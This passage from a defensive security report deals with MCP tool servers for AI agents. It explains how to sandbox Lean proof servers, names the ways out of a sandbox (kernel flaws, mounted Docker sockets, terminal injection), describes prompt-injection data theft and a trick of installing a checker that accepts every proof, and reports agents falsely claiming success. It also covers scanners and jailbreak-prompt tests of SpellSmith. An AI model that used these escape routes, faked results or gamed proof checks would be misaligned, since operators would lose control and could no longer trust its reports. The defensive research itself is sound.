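    "--tmpfs", "/tmp", "--tmpfs", "/home/agent",
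    "--remount-ro", "/",
    "--clearenv",
    "--setenv", "PATH", "/opt/lean/bin:/usr/bin",
    "--setenv", "HOME", "/home/agent",
    "--chdir", "/work", "--new-session", "--die-with-parent",
]
command = SANDBOX + ["/opt/lean/bin/proof-server"]
```

The last item is the tool server itself, so its handlers and any Lean process they start have the same limits.

#### One writable folder

`--bind` makes the problem's folder the only place on disk where the server can write. This protects the user's documents, other problems' folders, and scripts that start automatically. Without this limit, a proof could change a start-up file in the home folder, and the next terminal window would run that file outside the sandbox.

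The workspace still needs care because an engineer who opens the finished proof in an ordinary Lean editor runs its code again, with their own permissions.

#### Read-only system files

`--ro-bind` lets the server use Lean and the system's programs but not change them. Developers often install Lean in their home folder, where any program they run can replace it. If the server could write to that folder, code in one proof could install a checker that accepts every later proof, correct or not. Limperg mentioned a similar trick against an automatic proof-testing system.

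Programs can still read files in a folder mounted read-only. One example on ArchWiki mounts the entire disk this way, which prevents changes but exposes every key and document that the account can open.

#### Private temporary and home folders

`--tmpfs` creates an empty folder in memory that disappears when the sandbox closes. Programs that expect a home folder or temporary storage then work normally, but they can't find the user's SSH keys, browser data or files that other programs left in `/tmp`. One run also can't leave a settings file there for the next. Without these folders, some programs would fail, and an operator might fix that by mounting the real home folder, exposing everything in it.

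#### A whitelisted environment

`--clearenv` removes nearly all environment variables, and each `--setenv` adds one. The program that calls the language models probably has the providers' API keys in its environment, which a process it starts would normally inherit. Without `--clearenv`, one line of Lean could print those keys into a tool result. Bubblewrap also has `--unsetenv`, which removes a single named variable, but this is a denylist and would miss any key added later under a new name.

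#### No network

`--unshare-all` gives the sandbox its own network with no outside connection, so code can't send out data it can read, download a program or contact a database on the same machine. Without this setting, the model could also look up a published proof during a benchmark.

A tool server can run without network access because a local host communicates with it through standard input and output. This is an advantage over sandboxing the whole agent, as Urban (2026) did with OpenAI's Codex in *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks*. Codex has to contact OpenAI's models, so Urban's sandbox presumably needed a network connection.

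`--unshare-all` also hides processes outside the sandbox, so code inside can't stop them. `--new-session` disconnects the sandbox from the terminal. Without it, according to the manual, a sandboxed program may be able to enter commands into the terminal, which would then run outside the sandbox.

#### Testing the limits

A mistake in these settings causes no error in normal use, so the operator should test them with harmless code. The maintainers of lean-eval, which generates AutoformBench's workspaces, test the sandbox where they check submitted proofs in this way. According to leanprover, one test file tries to write in five places, and only the write to the build folder is allowed to succeed. Another test puts dummy secrets in the environment and confirms that Lean code can't read them.

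Their sandbox uses landrun. The tests run again before every submission, partly because landrun, as they use it, silently starts a program without protection if the Linux version doesn't support its restrictions. Bubblewrap, by contrast, stops with an error if it can't set up the basic parts of the sandbox.

### Containers, virtual machines and WebAssembly

Bubblewrap and containers use the same features of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Other sandboxes share more or less with the host machine:

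| Sandbox | Shared with the host | Separate | Ways out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bubblewrap | the kernel, mounted folders and usually the host's installed programs | the view of files, processes and network | a kernel flaw, or a mount that exposes too much |
| Container, such as Docker | the kernel and mounted folders | the same, plus its own system files | the same |
| Virtual machine | the hardware, through a program called a hypervisor, and any shared folders | a whole operating system with its own kernel | a hypervisor flaw, or a shared folder |
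| WebAssembly | the process of the program that runs it, and the functions that program offers | a block of memory | a flaw in the runtime, or an offered function that can do too much |

A virtual machine is the strongest choice for code from strangers, because a flaw in the kernel inside it doesn't by itself give access to the host. But it takes more memory and usually starts more slowly. Sandboxes can be nested. AutoformBench runs the agent in Docker and also runs its tool servers under Bubblewrap.

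#### Pydantic's Python server

WebAssembly is a compact code format first made for web browsers. A WebAssembly program can open a file or a connection only by calling functions that the surrounding program provides. This makes it attractive for running a model's code quickly inside an existing application.

Pydantic, a company that makes Python tools, made a server called `mcp-run-python`. It ran Pyodide, a version of Python compiled to WebAssembly, inside Deno, a JavaScript runtime (Willison, 2025, *MCP Run Python*). Its single tool, `run_python_code`, accepted any Python text. In its documentation, also titled *MCP Run Python*, Pydantic promised a secure environment isolated from the host system.

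WebAssembly's separate memory didn't stop scripts from taking over the server's tools, because they used the JavaScript bridge that the surrounding program provided. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp-Run-Python package* (2026) lists another flaw, in the outer layer. Deno can restrict a program's network access, but the server's settings allowed connections to the host machine, so a script could send requests to internal services. The server needed some network access to install packages that scripts requested.

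Pydantic archived the project on 30 January 2026 because, according to the notice on the project's page, there is "just no safe way" to run Python in Pyodide with reasonable delay. The copy of the notice on Glama's *MCP Run Python* adds that the underlying tools weren't designed as sandboxes for untrusted code. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2628* (2026) reports no patch for the bridge and advises users to stop using the package immediately. Yet DepScope's *mcp-run-python*, an automated package-rating page, calls the package "safe to use" while listing both unfixed flaws, and counts 6,588 downloads a week.

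The planned successor, Monty, is a new Python interpreter written in Rust. According to the README in a copy of *Monty* that its owner archived in April 2026, it is experimental and starts in microseconds, compared with hundreds of milliseconds for a container. Monty runs only part of Python. When Willison wrote *Running Pydantic’s Monty Rust sandboxed Python subset in WebAssembly*, it didn't yet support classes, but he expected models to read the error message and rewrite the code without them.

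Like the small formula evaluator for dynamic pressure, Monty leaves features out instead of trying to block them. Any flaw in the interpreter would still give an attacker access to the application's process. Leaving features out doesn't help with Lean, because existing proofs depend on Lean's tactics.

### What confinement leaves open

#### Readable data and returned results

A sandbox without a network can still leak data through its results. Suppose an engineer mounts a folder with an unpublished design, and a downloaded proof file contains code that prints the design into the build log. The server returns the log to the model as a tool result. If planted text causes the model to email the log through another server, the design leaves the machine even though the Lean process had no network access.

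Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025), in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, conclude that network isolation gives limited protection when an agent can use several servers. They use Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The operator therefore has to look for this combination across all the servers a model can use. Shen and colleagues describe a case from early 2025 in which a hostile file in a public GitHub project led an assistant to use a second tool to take data from private projects. Sandboxing didn't stop it, because the assistant used access that its user had granted.

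A sandbox also can't guarantee that a result is true. AutoformBench ignores `submit_report` when grading. It copies only the proof file and its helper folder into a fresh workspace, where a program called Comparator checks that the theorem hasn't changed and that the proof uses only permitted assumptions. Of 2,969 recorded reports, 10 didn't match the result of this check, and all 10 were false reports of success.

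#### Exhausted resources

Bubblewrap's manual lists no option that limits processor time or memory. Its `--size` option caps only the temporary folders, so a proof attempt can still use up the machine's memory, and files in the workspace can fill the disk. The load can be heavy even without an attack. With all tools available, Gemini 3.7 Flash called `build` a median of 69 times per problem and the Lean session about 106 times.

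Linux's service manager, systemd, can start the sandbox with limits on memory, processor time and the number of processes. The operator needs these limits even with a cap on AI spending, such as AutoformBench's 200 dollars per problem, because a single inexpensive call can start a calculation that never ends. The operator also needs a disk quota and a time limit for each call, as with the pipe-flow simulator.

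#### Flaws in the sandbox

Code under Bubblewrap or in a container still uses the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw may let it escape. Even the most careful procedure in Lean's manual relies on the sandbox being secure. Lean's *Comparator* builds submitted proofs under landrun, which has a vulnerability that Linux 7.1 is due to fix. To guard against it, the README gives a start command that blocks Unix sockets, which connect programs on the same machine. Operators have to keep the kernel and the sandbox program up to date, and shouldn't run the sandbox from an administrator account.

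#### A mounted Docker socket

Some tool servers start a new container for each script. If such a server runs in a container itself, the operator may mount the Docker socket in that container. The socket is the file programs use to send commands to Docker. In a standard installation, Docker runs as root and will start a container with the host's entire disk mounted on request, so code that reaches the socket can control the host.

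Mounting the socket read-only in Bubblewrap doesn't stop a program from connecting to it, and cutting off the network doesn't either, because the connection goes through a file. The operator should leave the socket out of the sandbox and have a small program outside start the containers. That program should accept only fixed requests, such as "run this job in the standard container", and should not let the caller choose folders or privileges.

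### Why fixed actions are still useful in a sandbox

As in the CFX server, fixed actions mainly prevent accidents when another tool can run any code. Urban gave the coding agent unlimited powers inside Bubblewrap and saw no serious harm, but he was glad of the isolation because the agent several times got confused about file names and data locations. A sandbox protects the rest of the machine from such mistakes but can't protect the project folder, where the agent has to write. There, a file tool can refuse to overwrite the original theorem, and `build` always checks the same target.

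Fixed actions also help the operator limit what the sandbox can access. A server that only edits, searches and builds Lean files needs one writable folder and no network. With a general shell, users will soon want to install packages or upload their work, and each request gives the operator a reason to mount another folder or open the network, as package installation did for `mcp-run-python`.

The sandbox can also enforce the list of allowed actions. Bubblewrap doesn't restrict which of the visible programs a process may start, so a proof in AutoformBench can probably run any tool in the mounted system folders. Comparator's sandbox permits only the few programs its build needs. When lean-eval's maintainers tested it in May 2026, Lean code could start another copy of Lean, but not a shell or any other program they tried.

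Models in this field seem to lose little by working without a shell. GPT-6 Astra proved 281 of the 341 theorems with AutoformBench's tools. Claude Opus 5 proved 218 in Claude Code, a coding agent, with its shell tool turned off, and 211 in the benchmark's own setup. Arnal and colleagues didn't test a setup with a shell, so the models might have proved a few more theorems with one.

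## How common these flaws are and how well remedies worked

Researchers found the flaws in bytebot and `mcp_vegalite_server` by searching thousands of MCP servers for such mistakes. In four surveys from 2025 and 2026, the share of flawed servers ranged from 0.2% to nearly 10%, mostly because the surveys differed in what they counted as a flaw.

### From a suspicious line of code to a confirmed flaw

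Sun and colleagues searched with VIPER-MCP, which works in two stages. The first reads a server's source code without running it. It marks every tool argument as tainted, meaning an attacker may control it, and follows the value through the handler's assignments and function calls. VIPER-MCP raises an alert if the value can reach a dangerous function, such as Node's `exec`, without the code making it safe on the way. Its list of dangerous functions has 93 entries for JavaScript and TypeScript and 274 for Python.

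An alert gives only a file and a line, and one file may contain the handlers of twenty tools. VIPER-MCP therefore looks for the smallest function that encloses the suspicious line. This function usually shows which tool an attacker would have to target.

In the second stage, VIPER-MCP starts the server, connects a live agent to it and gives the agent a request meant to trigger the flaw. Hooks on the dangerous functions record the values that reach them, so the evidence doesn't depend on the agent's account of what it did. In the large scan, a flaw counted as confirmed only if the agent called the right tool, the attacker's text reached the dangerous function, and this produced an observable effect.

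Sun and colleagues ran this on 39,884 public repositories and reported the results in May 2026. They confirmed 106 new flaws, or about one for every 376 repositories, and 67 of the flaws had CVE numbers by then. The paper doesn't sort all 106 by type, but its list of flaws with CVE numbers has 66 entries:

| Type of flaw | Entries |
| --- | --- |
| Command injection | 34 |
| Path traversal (a path that leads outside the permitted folder) | 23 |
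| Server-side request forgery (the server fetches an address the attacker chose, such as an internal service) | 8 |
| Path traversal and request forgery together | 1 |

The list also includes engineering tools. An independent developer's MATLAB server had a path traversal flaw, and `gmx-vmd-mcp`, which, judging by its name, works with the molecular simulator GROMACS, had a command injection flaw.

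#### Error rates

Sun and colleagues tested how often VIPER-MCP is wrong by running it on 130 servers with known flaws and 130 that two security experts had checked and judged sound. They compared it with two existing scanners. MCPSafetyScanner uses a group of agents to probe a running server. Cisco's MCP Scanner uses a language model to assess the server's tool descriptions and other metadata.

| Scanner | False alarms on 130 sound servers | Misses on 130 flawed servers |
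| --- | --- | --- |
| VIPER-MCP | 0 (0%) | 10 (7.7%) |
| MCPSafetyScanner | 56 (43.1%) | 83 (63.8%) |
| Cisco's MCP Scanner | 32 (24.6%) | 95 (73.1%) |

The overall miss rate understates how often VIPER-MCP misses flaws, since 67 of the flawed servers were in the test only because VIPER-MCP had already found them. If it found all 67 again, its ten misses were among the other 63 servers, a rate of about 16%, which would still be much lower than either rival's overall rate. Cisco's 95 misses fit the evidence from bytebot's file-writing tool that a tool's description is a poor guide to what its handler does.

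#### What the total leaves out

Sun and colleagues exclude tools that exist to run commands, so their total of 106 flaws includes coding mistakes, such as those in a carelessly written Git tool, but not servers that openly give the model a shell. The total is therefore far too low to use as a count of servers through which a model can run any code.

The line between a command-injection flaw and intended command execution isn't always clear. One entry on the CVE list is `command-executor-mcp-server`, whose name suggests it was built to run commands.

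*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how many tools this rule excludes. Running terminal commands was the main purpose of 5.0% of the 1,856 tools it covered from 100 popular servers, or about 93 tools. That is nearly as many as the confirmed flaws in the entire scan of 39,884 repositories.

VIPER-MCP also doesn't check whether model-written text reaches `eval`, which its developers give as one reason it misses flaws. For functions that write files, it checks whether an attacker controls the path but not the contents, so it would raise no alert for a handler that copies the model's text into an OpenFOAM case. It can't test a server that needs an outside service to start, which probably rules out many servers for commercial simulators.

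### Three other surveys

In *Same Name, Different Server*, a September 2026 census of the official MCP registry, Kraishan (2026) scanned the source code of 14,353 of the 21,643 listed servers. The scanner searched up to 40 files per repository for text patterns and flagged 152 servers (1.06% of those scanned) for possible command or code injection.

Kraishan then read 42 of these warnings and judged only seven correct. A text pattern can match a call to `exec`, but it can't show whether a tool argument ever reaches that call. If the same share of all the warnings (17%) is correct, about 25 servers have a real flaw, or 0.18% of those scanned.

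For *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) found 640 servers running on the public internet and, in July 2026, ran automated attacks on 414 of them. After checking the flaws by hand, Padilla reported 68 to the servers' developers. These include database injection, request forgery, path traversal and the insertion of instructions into a prompt template. Padilla's program called the tools directly, without a language model, as anyone on the internet could.

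The earliest of the four surveys is by Li and Gao, who collected 67,057 listings from six registries in June and July 2025. They scanned servers from four of the registries, which had 52,539 listings in total, and the scanner reported exploitable flaws in 833 servers, or about 1.6%. According to Padilla, the scan matched patterns and never contacted a live server.

| Survey | Population | Method | Result |
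| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Li and Gao, 2025 | 67,057 listings in six registries | pattern scan of servers from four registries | 833 servers flagged as exploitable |
| Sun and colleagues, May 2026 | 39,884 GitHub repositories | code tracing, then an attack through a live agent | 106 confirmed flaws |
| Padilla, July 2026 | 640 servers on the public internet, 414 of them tested | direct attacks, with the strongest findings checked by hand | 68 reported flaws |
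| Kraishan, September 2026 | 21,643 servers in the official registry, 14,353 of them scanned | text patterns, with a sample checked by hand | 152 servers with injection warnings, about 25 of them probably real |

#### Warnings and confirmed flaws

A scanner warning means that code resembles a known mistake, whereas a flaw is confirmed when someone has shown that the mistake has an effect. Kraishan checked the results by hand and found that the raw scan had overstated injection flaws by a factor of six. Kraishan suspects that such differences between scanners explain much of the disagreement among published rates, including an earlier study's 7.2%. Li and Gao's 833 servers are closer in kind to Kraishan's 152 warnings than to the 106 confirmed flaws.

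Besides 68 checked flaws, Padilla's study lists command-injection findings on 38 of the 414 servers, or 9.2%. These findings come from automated tests whose error rate Padilla hasn't measured. The tests accept the attack text appearing in a server's reply as one sign of a flaw, but a harmless tool can also produce such a reply by repeating a rejected value in its error message. The command-injection category also includes database injection, so the 9.2% can't be compared with the command-injection rates from other surveys.

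Two of the surveys found fairly similar rates of command injection, once unconfirmed warnings are excluded. About half of the entries on VIPER-MCP's list that give a flaw type are command injection. If that share holds for all 106 flaws, about 55 were command injection, in 39,884 repositories, or 0.14%. Kraishan's corrected rate is 0.18%, with an uncertainty range of 0.09% to 0.32%. The agreement may be partly luck, because the populations differ and Kraishan's category includes code injection. Both methods miss some flaws and produce very few false positives, so the true rate of accidental command injection is probably at least one or two servers in a thousand.

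#### Population

That rate is low partly because most published servers are small and obscure. The median server in Kraishan's census had one GitHub star, and many servers don't start programs at all. The rate among servers that do start programs must be higher, but none of the surveys reports it.

Padilla counted 687 tools on the public internet that offered to run shell commands without a login. Padilla identified them mainly by their names and descriptions, so some may be less powerful than they sound. One server can have many such tools, so the number of servers is more informative. In the scan of 21 July, 41 of 464 servers had the highest severity rating, which Padilla equates with shell access for anyone. On these figures, deliberate shell access open to strangers was far more common on public servers than accidental command injection was in published code.

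Popularity doesn't help much in choosing a safe server. Kraishan found no correlation between a server's stars and its number of warnings. Reviewing the code helps more, but a review covers only one version. Of the servers with more than one version in the registry, 51% had changed their description, packages or network address between versions. The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so a tool could gain a new free-text argument without the registry showing it. An operator who has reviewed a server should install the exact version they reviewed.

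### What happened after disclosure

To study what happens once a flaw is public, Shi and colleagues collected 53 disclosed flaws in 45 servers from the US vulnerability database and from reports on GitHub, up to February 2026. Command injection was the largest group with 27, followed by path traversal with nine. Two were code injection. Forty of the 53 arose when a model or other client called a tool, and 13 when the server registered its tools.

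These are shares of reported flaws. Command injection may be overrepresented because it is well known and fairly easy to search for. Fewer people would recognise a flaw that requires knowledge of a solver's input format, so it is less likely to be in a database.

Shi and colleagues found repairs for 41 of the flaws. A repair changed 203.6 lines of code in 3.3 files on average, which they see as evidence that such flaws take a lot of work to fix. The average is probably a poor guide to the work needed to fix the flaw itself. The paper gives no median, so a few large rewrites could account for much of the average, and developers often put tests or unrelated changes in the same update. The port template needed only `execFile` in place of `exec` and a few changed lines around it, and the chart server needs a one-line change. The redesign of `mcp-shell` was much larger, replacing one tool with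 18 new ones.

Of the 41 repairs, 19 replaced the unsafe code with a safer implementation, 17 sanitised the input by cleaning or checking it before use, three removed the feature and two isolated it. Four of the repairs left the flaw exploitable. The paper doesn't report which methods those four used, so we can't tell from it whether argument vectors failed less often than sanitising.

One incomplete repair was to the Markdownify server, which fetches a web page and converts it to plain text. An attacker could make it fetch pages from the internal network, so the developer added a check that refused private network addresses. The check was a denylist, like the character filters in `mcp-shell`, and a user then pointed out that it had the same known gaps as the project it came from.

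Repairs took an average of 37.3 days after disclosure. Unrepaired flaws had been public for an average of 92.3 days when the study ended.

### SpellSmith: a remedy written into the tool description

Shi and colleagues propose SpellSmith, a system for operators who can't wait for a repair or can't change the server's code. It doesn't change the handler, but tries to stop the model from sending the handler a harmful argument.

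SpellSmith estimates what could go wrong with a tool from its name, description and schema, then adds a warning to the description. For the toy tool `run_solver`, the warning might explain that the tool starts a program and that `case_name` could contain hidden commands, and instruct the model to refuse any name that looks like a command. Developers included security guidance in only 7% of the 1,856 tool descriptions in the study.

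In the last step, while the agent is working, the model reviews the user's request, its chosen tool and the arguments it has written before a call goes to the server. If the call looks like an attack, the model changes or refuses it. SpellSmith can also have the model review a result before using it in a later call.

#### The test

For the test, Shi and colleagues wrote 792 malicious prompts based on the flaws they had collected. The prompts target 130 tools on 45 servers and use ten kinds of jailbreak (wording designed to make a model ignore its safety training). The reported experiments used only one model, GPT-4o from 2024.

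The paper gives percentages, which correspond to these numbers of successful prompts out of 792:

| Tool description | Without the review step | With the review step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 506 | 25 |
| General warning about such flaws | 225 | 12 |
| Warning about the wrong type of flaw | 101 | 4 |
| SpellSmith's own warning | 72 | 1 |

The last figure, an attack success rate of 0.13%, is the paper's headline result. It is the share of prompts that worked in at least one attempt. Of all individual attempts, 0.04% worked.

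The review step accounts for most of the improvement, cutting the number of successful prompts from 506 to 25 even when the descriptions are unchanged. The warnings help too, but a warning about the wrong type of flaw works nearly as well as the right one, which suggests that the warnings mainly make the model more cautious in general. This is useful because SpellSmith can't see the code and will sometimes guess the wrong flaw. But a more cautious model may also refuse ordinary work, and the paper reports no test with harmless requests. A model that refused every call would have scored 0%, so the 0.13% means little without a figure for how much legitimate work the model still completes.

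In their introduction, Shi and colleagues also claim that SpellSmith is about as effective as repairs in code, at much lower cost, and that it withstands adversarial attacks. The paper reports no experiment that compares SpellSmith with repaired servers, and none in which attackers adapt their prompts to the defence.

### A model's judgement or a check in code

The best argument for SpellSmith is that operators can use it without the developer's help. An operator may depend on a server whose developer has stopped replying, and in the study, 12 of the 53 reports got either no answer or an answer but no repair. Adding text to a tool's description takes minutes and needs no access to the code. The same method covers command injection, path traversal and request forgery, each of which needs its own repair in code.

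The failure rates for code repairs and SpellSmith measure different things. Four of 41 code repairs left a hole, while one of 792 attack prompts succeeded with SpellSmith in place. A developer can test a repair, find the gap and close it, and a correct argument vector then stops shell injection however many attacks arrive. SpellSmith leaves the hole in place and relies on the model to recognise every attack. If each new prompt had one chance in 792 of working, an attacker would need about 550 prompts for an even chance of success. A real attacker could do better by learning from each failure.

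The VIPER-MCP tests show how much such learning can achieve. On one server, `context-sync`, the agent at first neutralised the dangerous characters in a path, but by the seventh round it passed them on unchanged. Sun and colleagues also tried five language models as the agent on the 130 servers with known flaws. When GPT-5.4-mini wrote and refined the attacks, they worked on 83 to 88 servers, depending on the agent's model. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly refused to help write attacks, yet as the agent it carried them out on 83 servers. A model that recognises an attack when asked to write one may therefore miss it inside an ordinary request. SpellSmith's warnings and review step, which these agents lacked, might have lowered the numbers.

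Some harmful arguments come from honest requests. When a user asks for the case `R&D`, for example, there is no attack for the model to recognise, so it can only refuse a legitimate name or pass it on and trigger the flaw.

SpellSmith also doesn't protect against callers that aren't language models. Padilla's program called tools directly, so neither a warning in a description nor a review step would have stopped it. An attacker can do the same to any server that accepts calls from strangers.

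For these reasons, a model's judgement can't replace a check in code. Sun and colleagues consider argument vectors the strongest of the code repairs they saw, because they remove the place where the injection happens. The SpellSmith paper's conclusion is more modest than its introduction and describes the method as complementary. The method seems reasonable as an extra layer, or for the weeks before a repair arrives, if the operator first checks that ordinary requests still succeed. If users can do without the flawed tool until then, switching it off is safer, provided the server also refuses direct calls to it.
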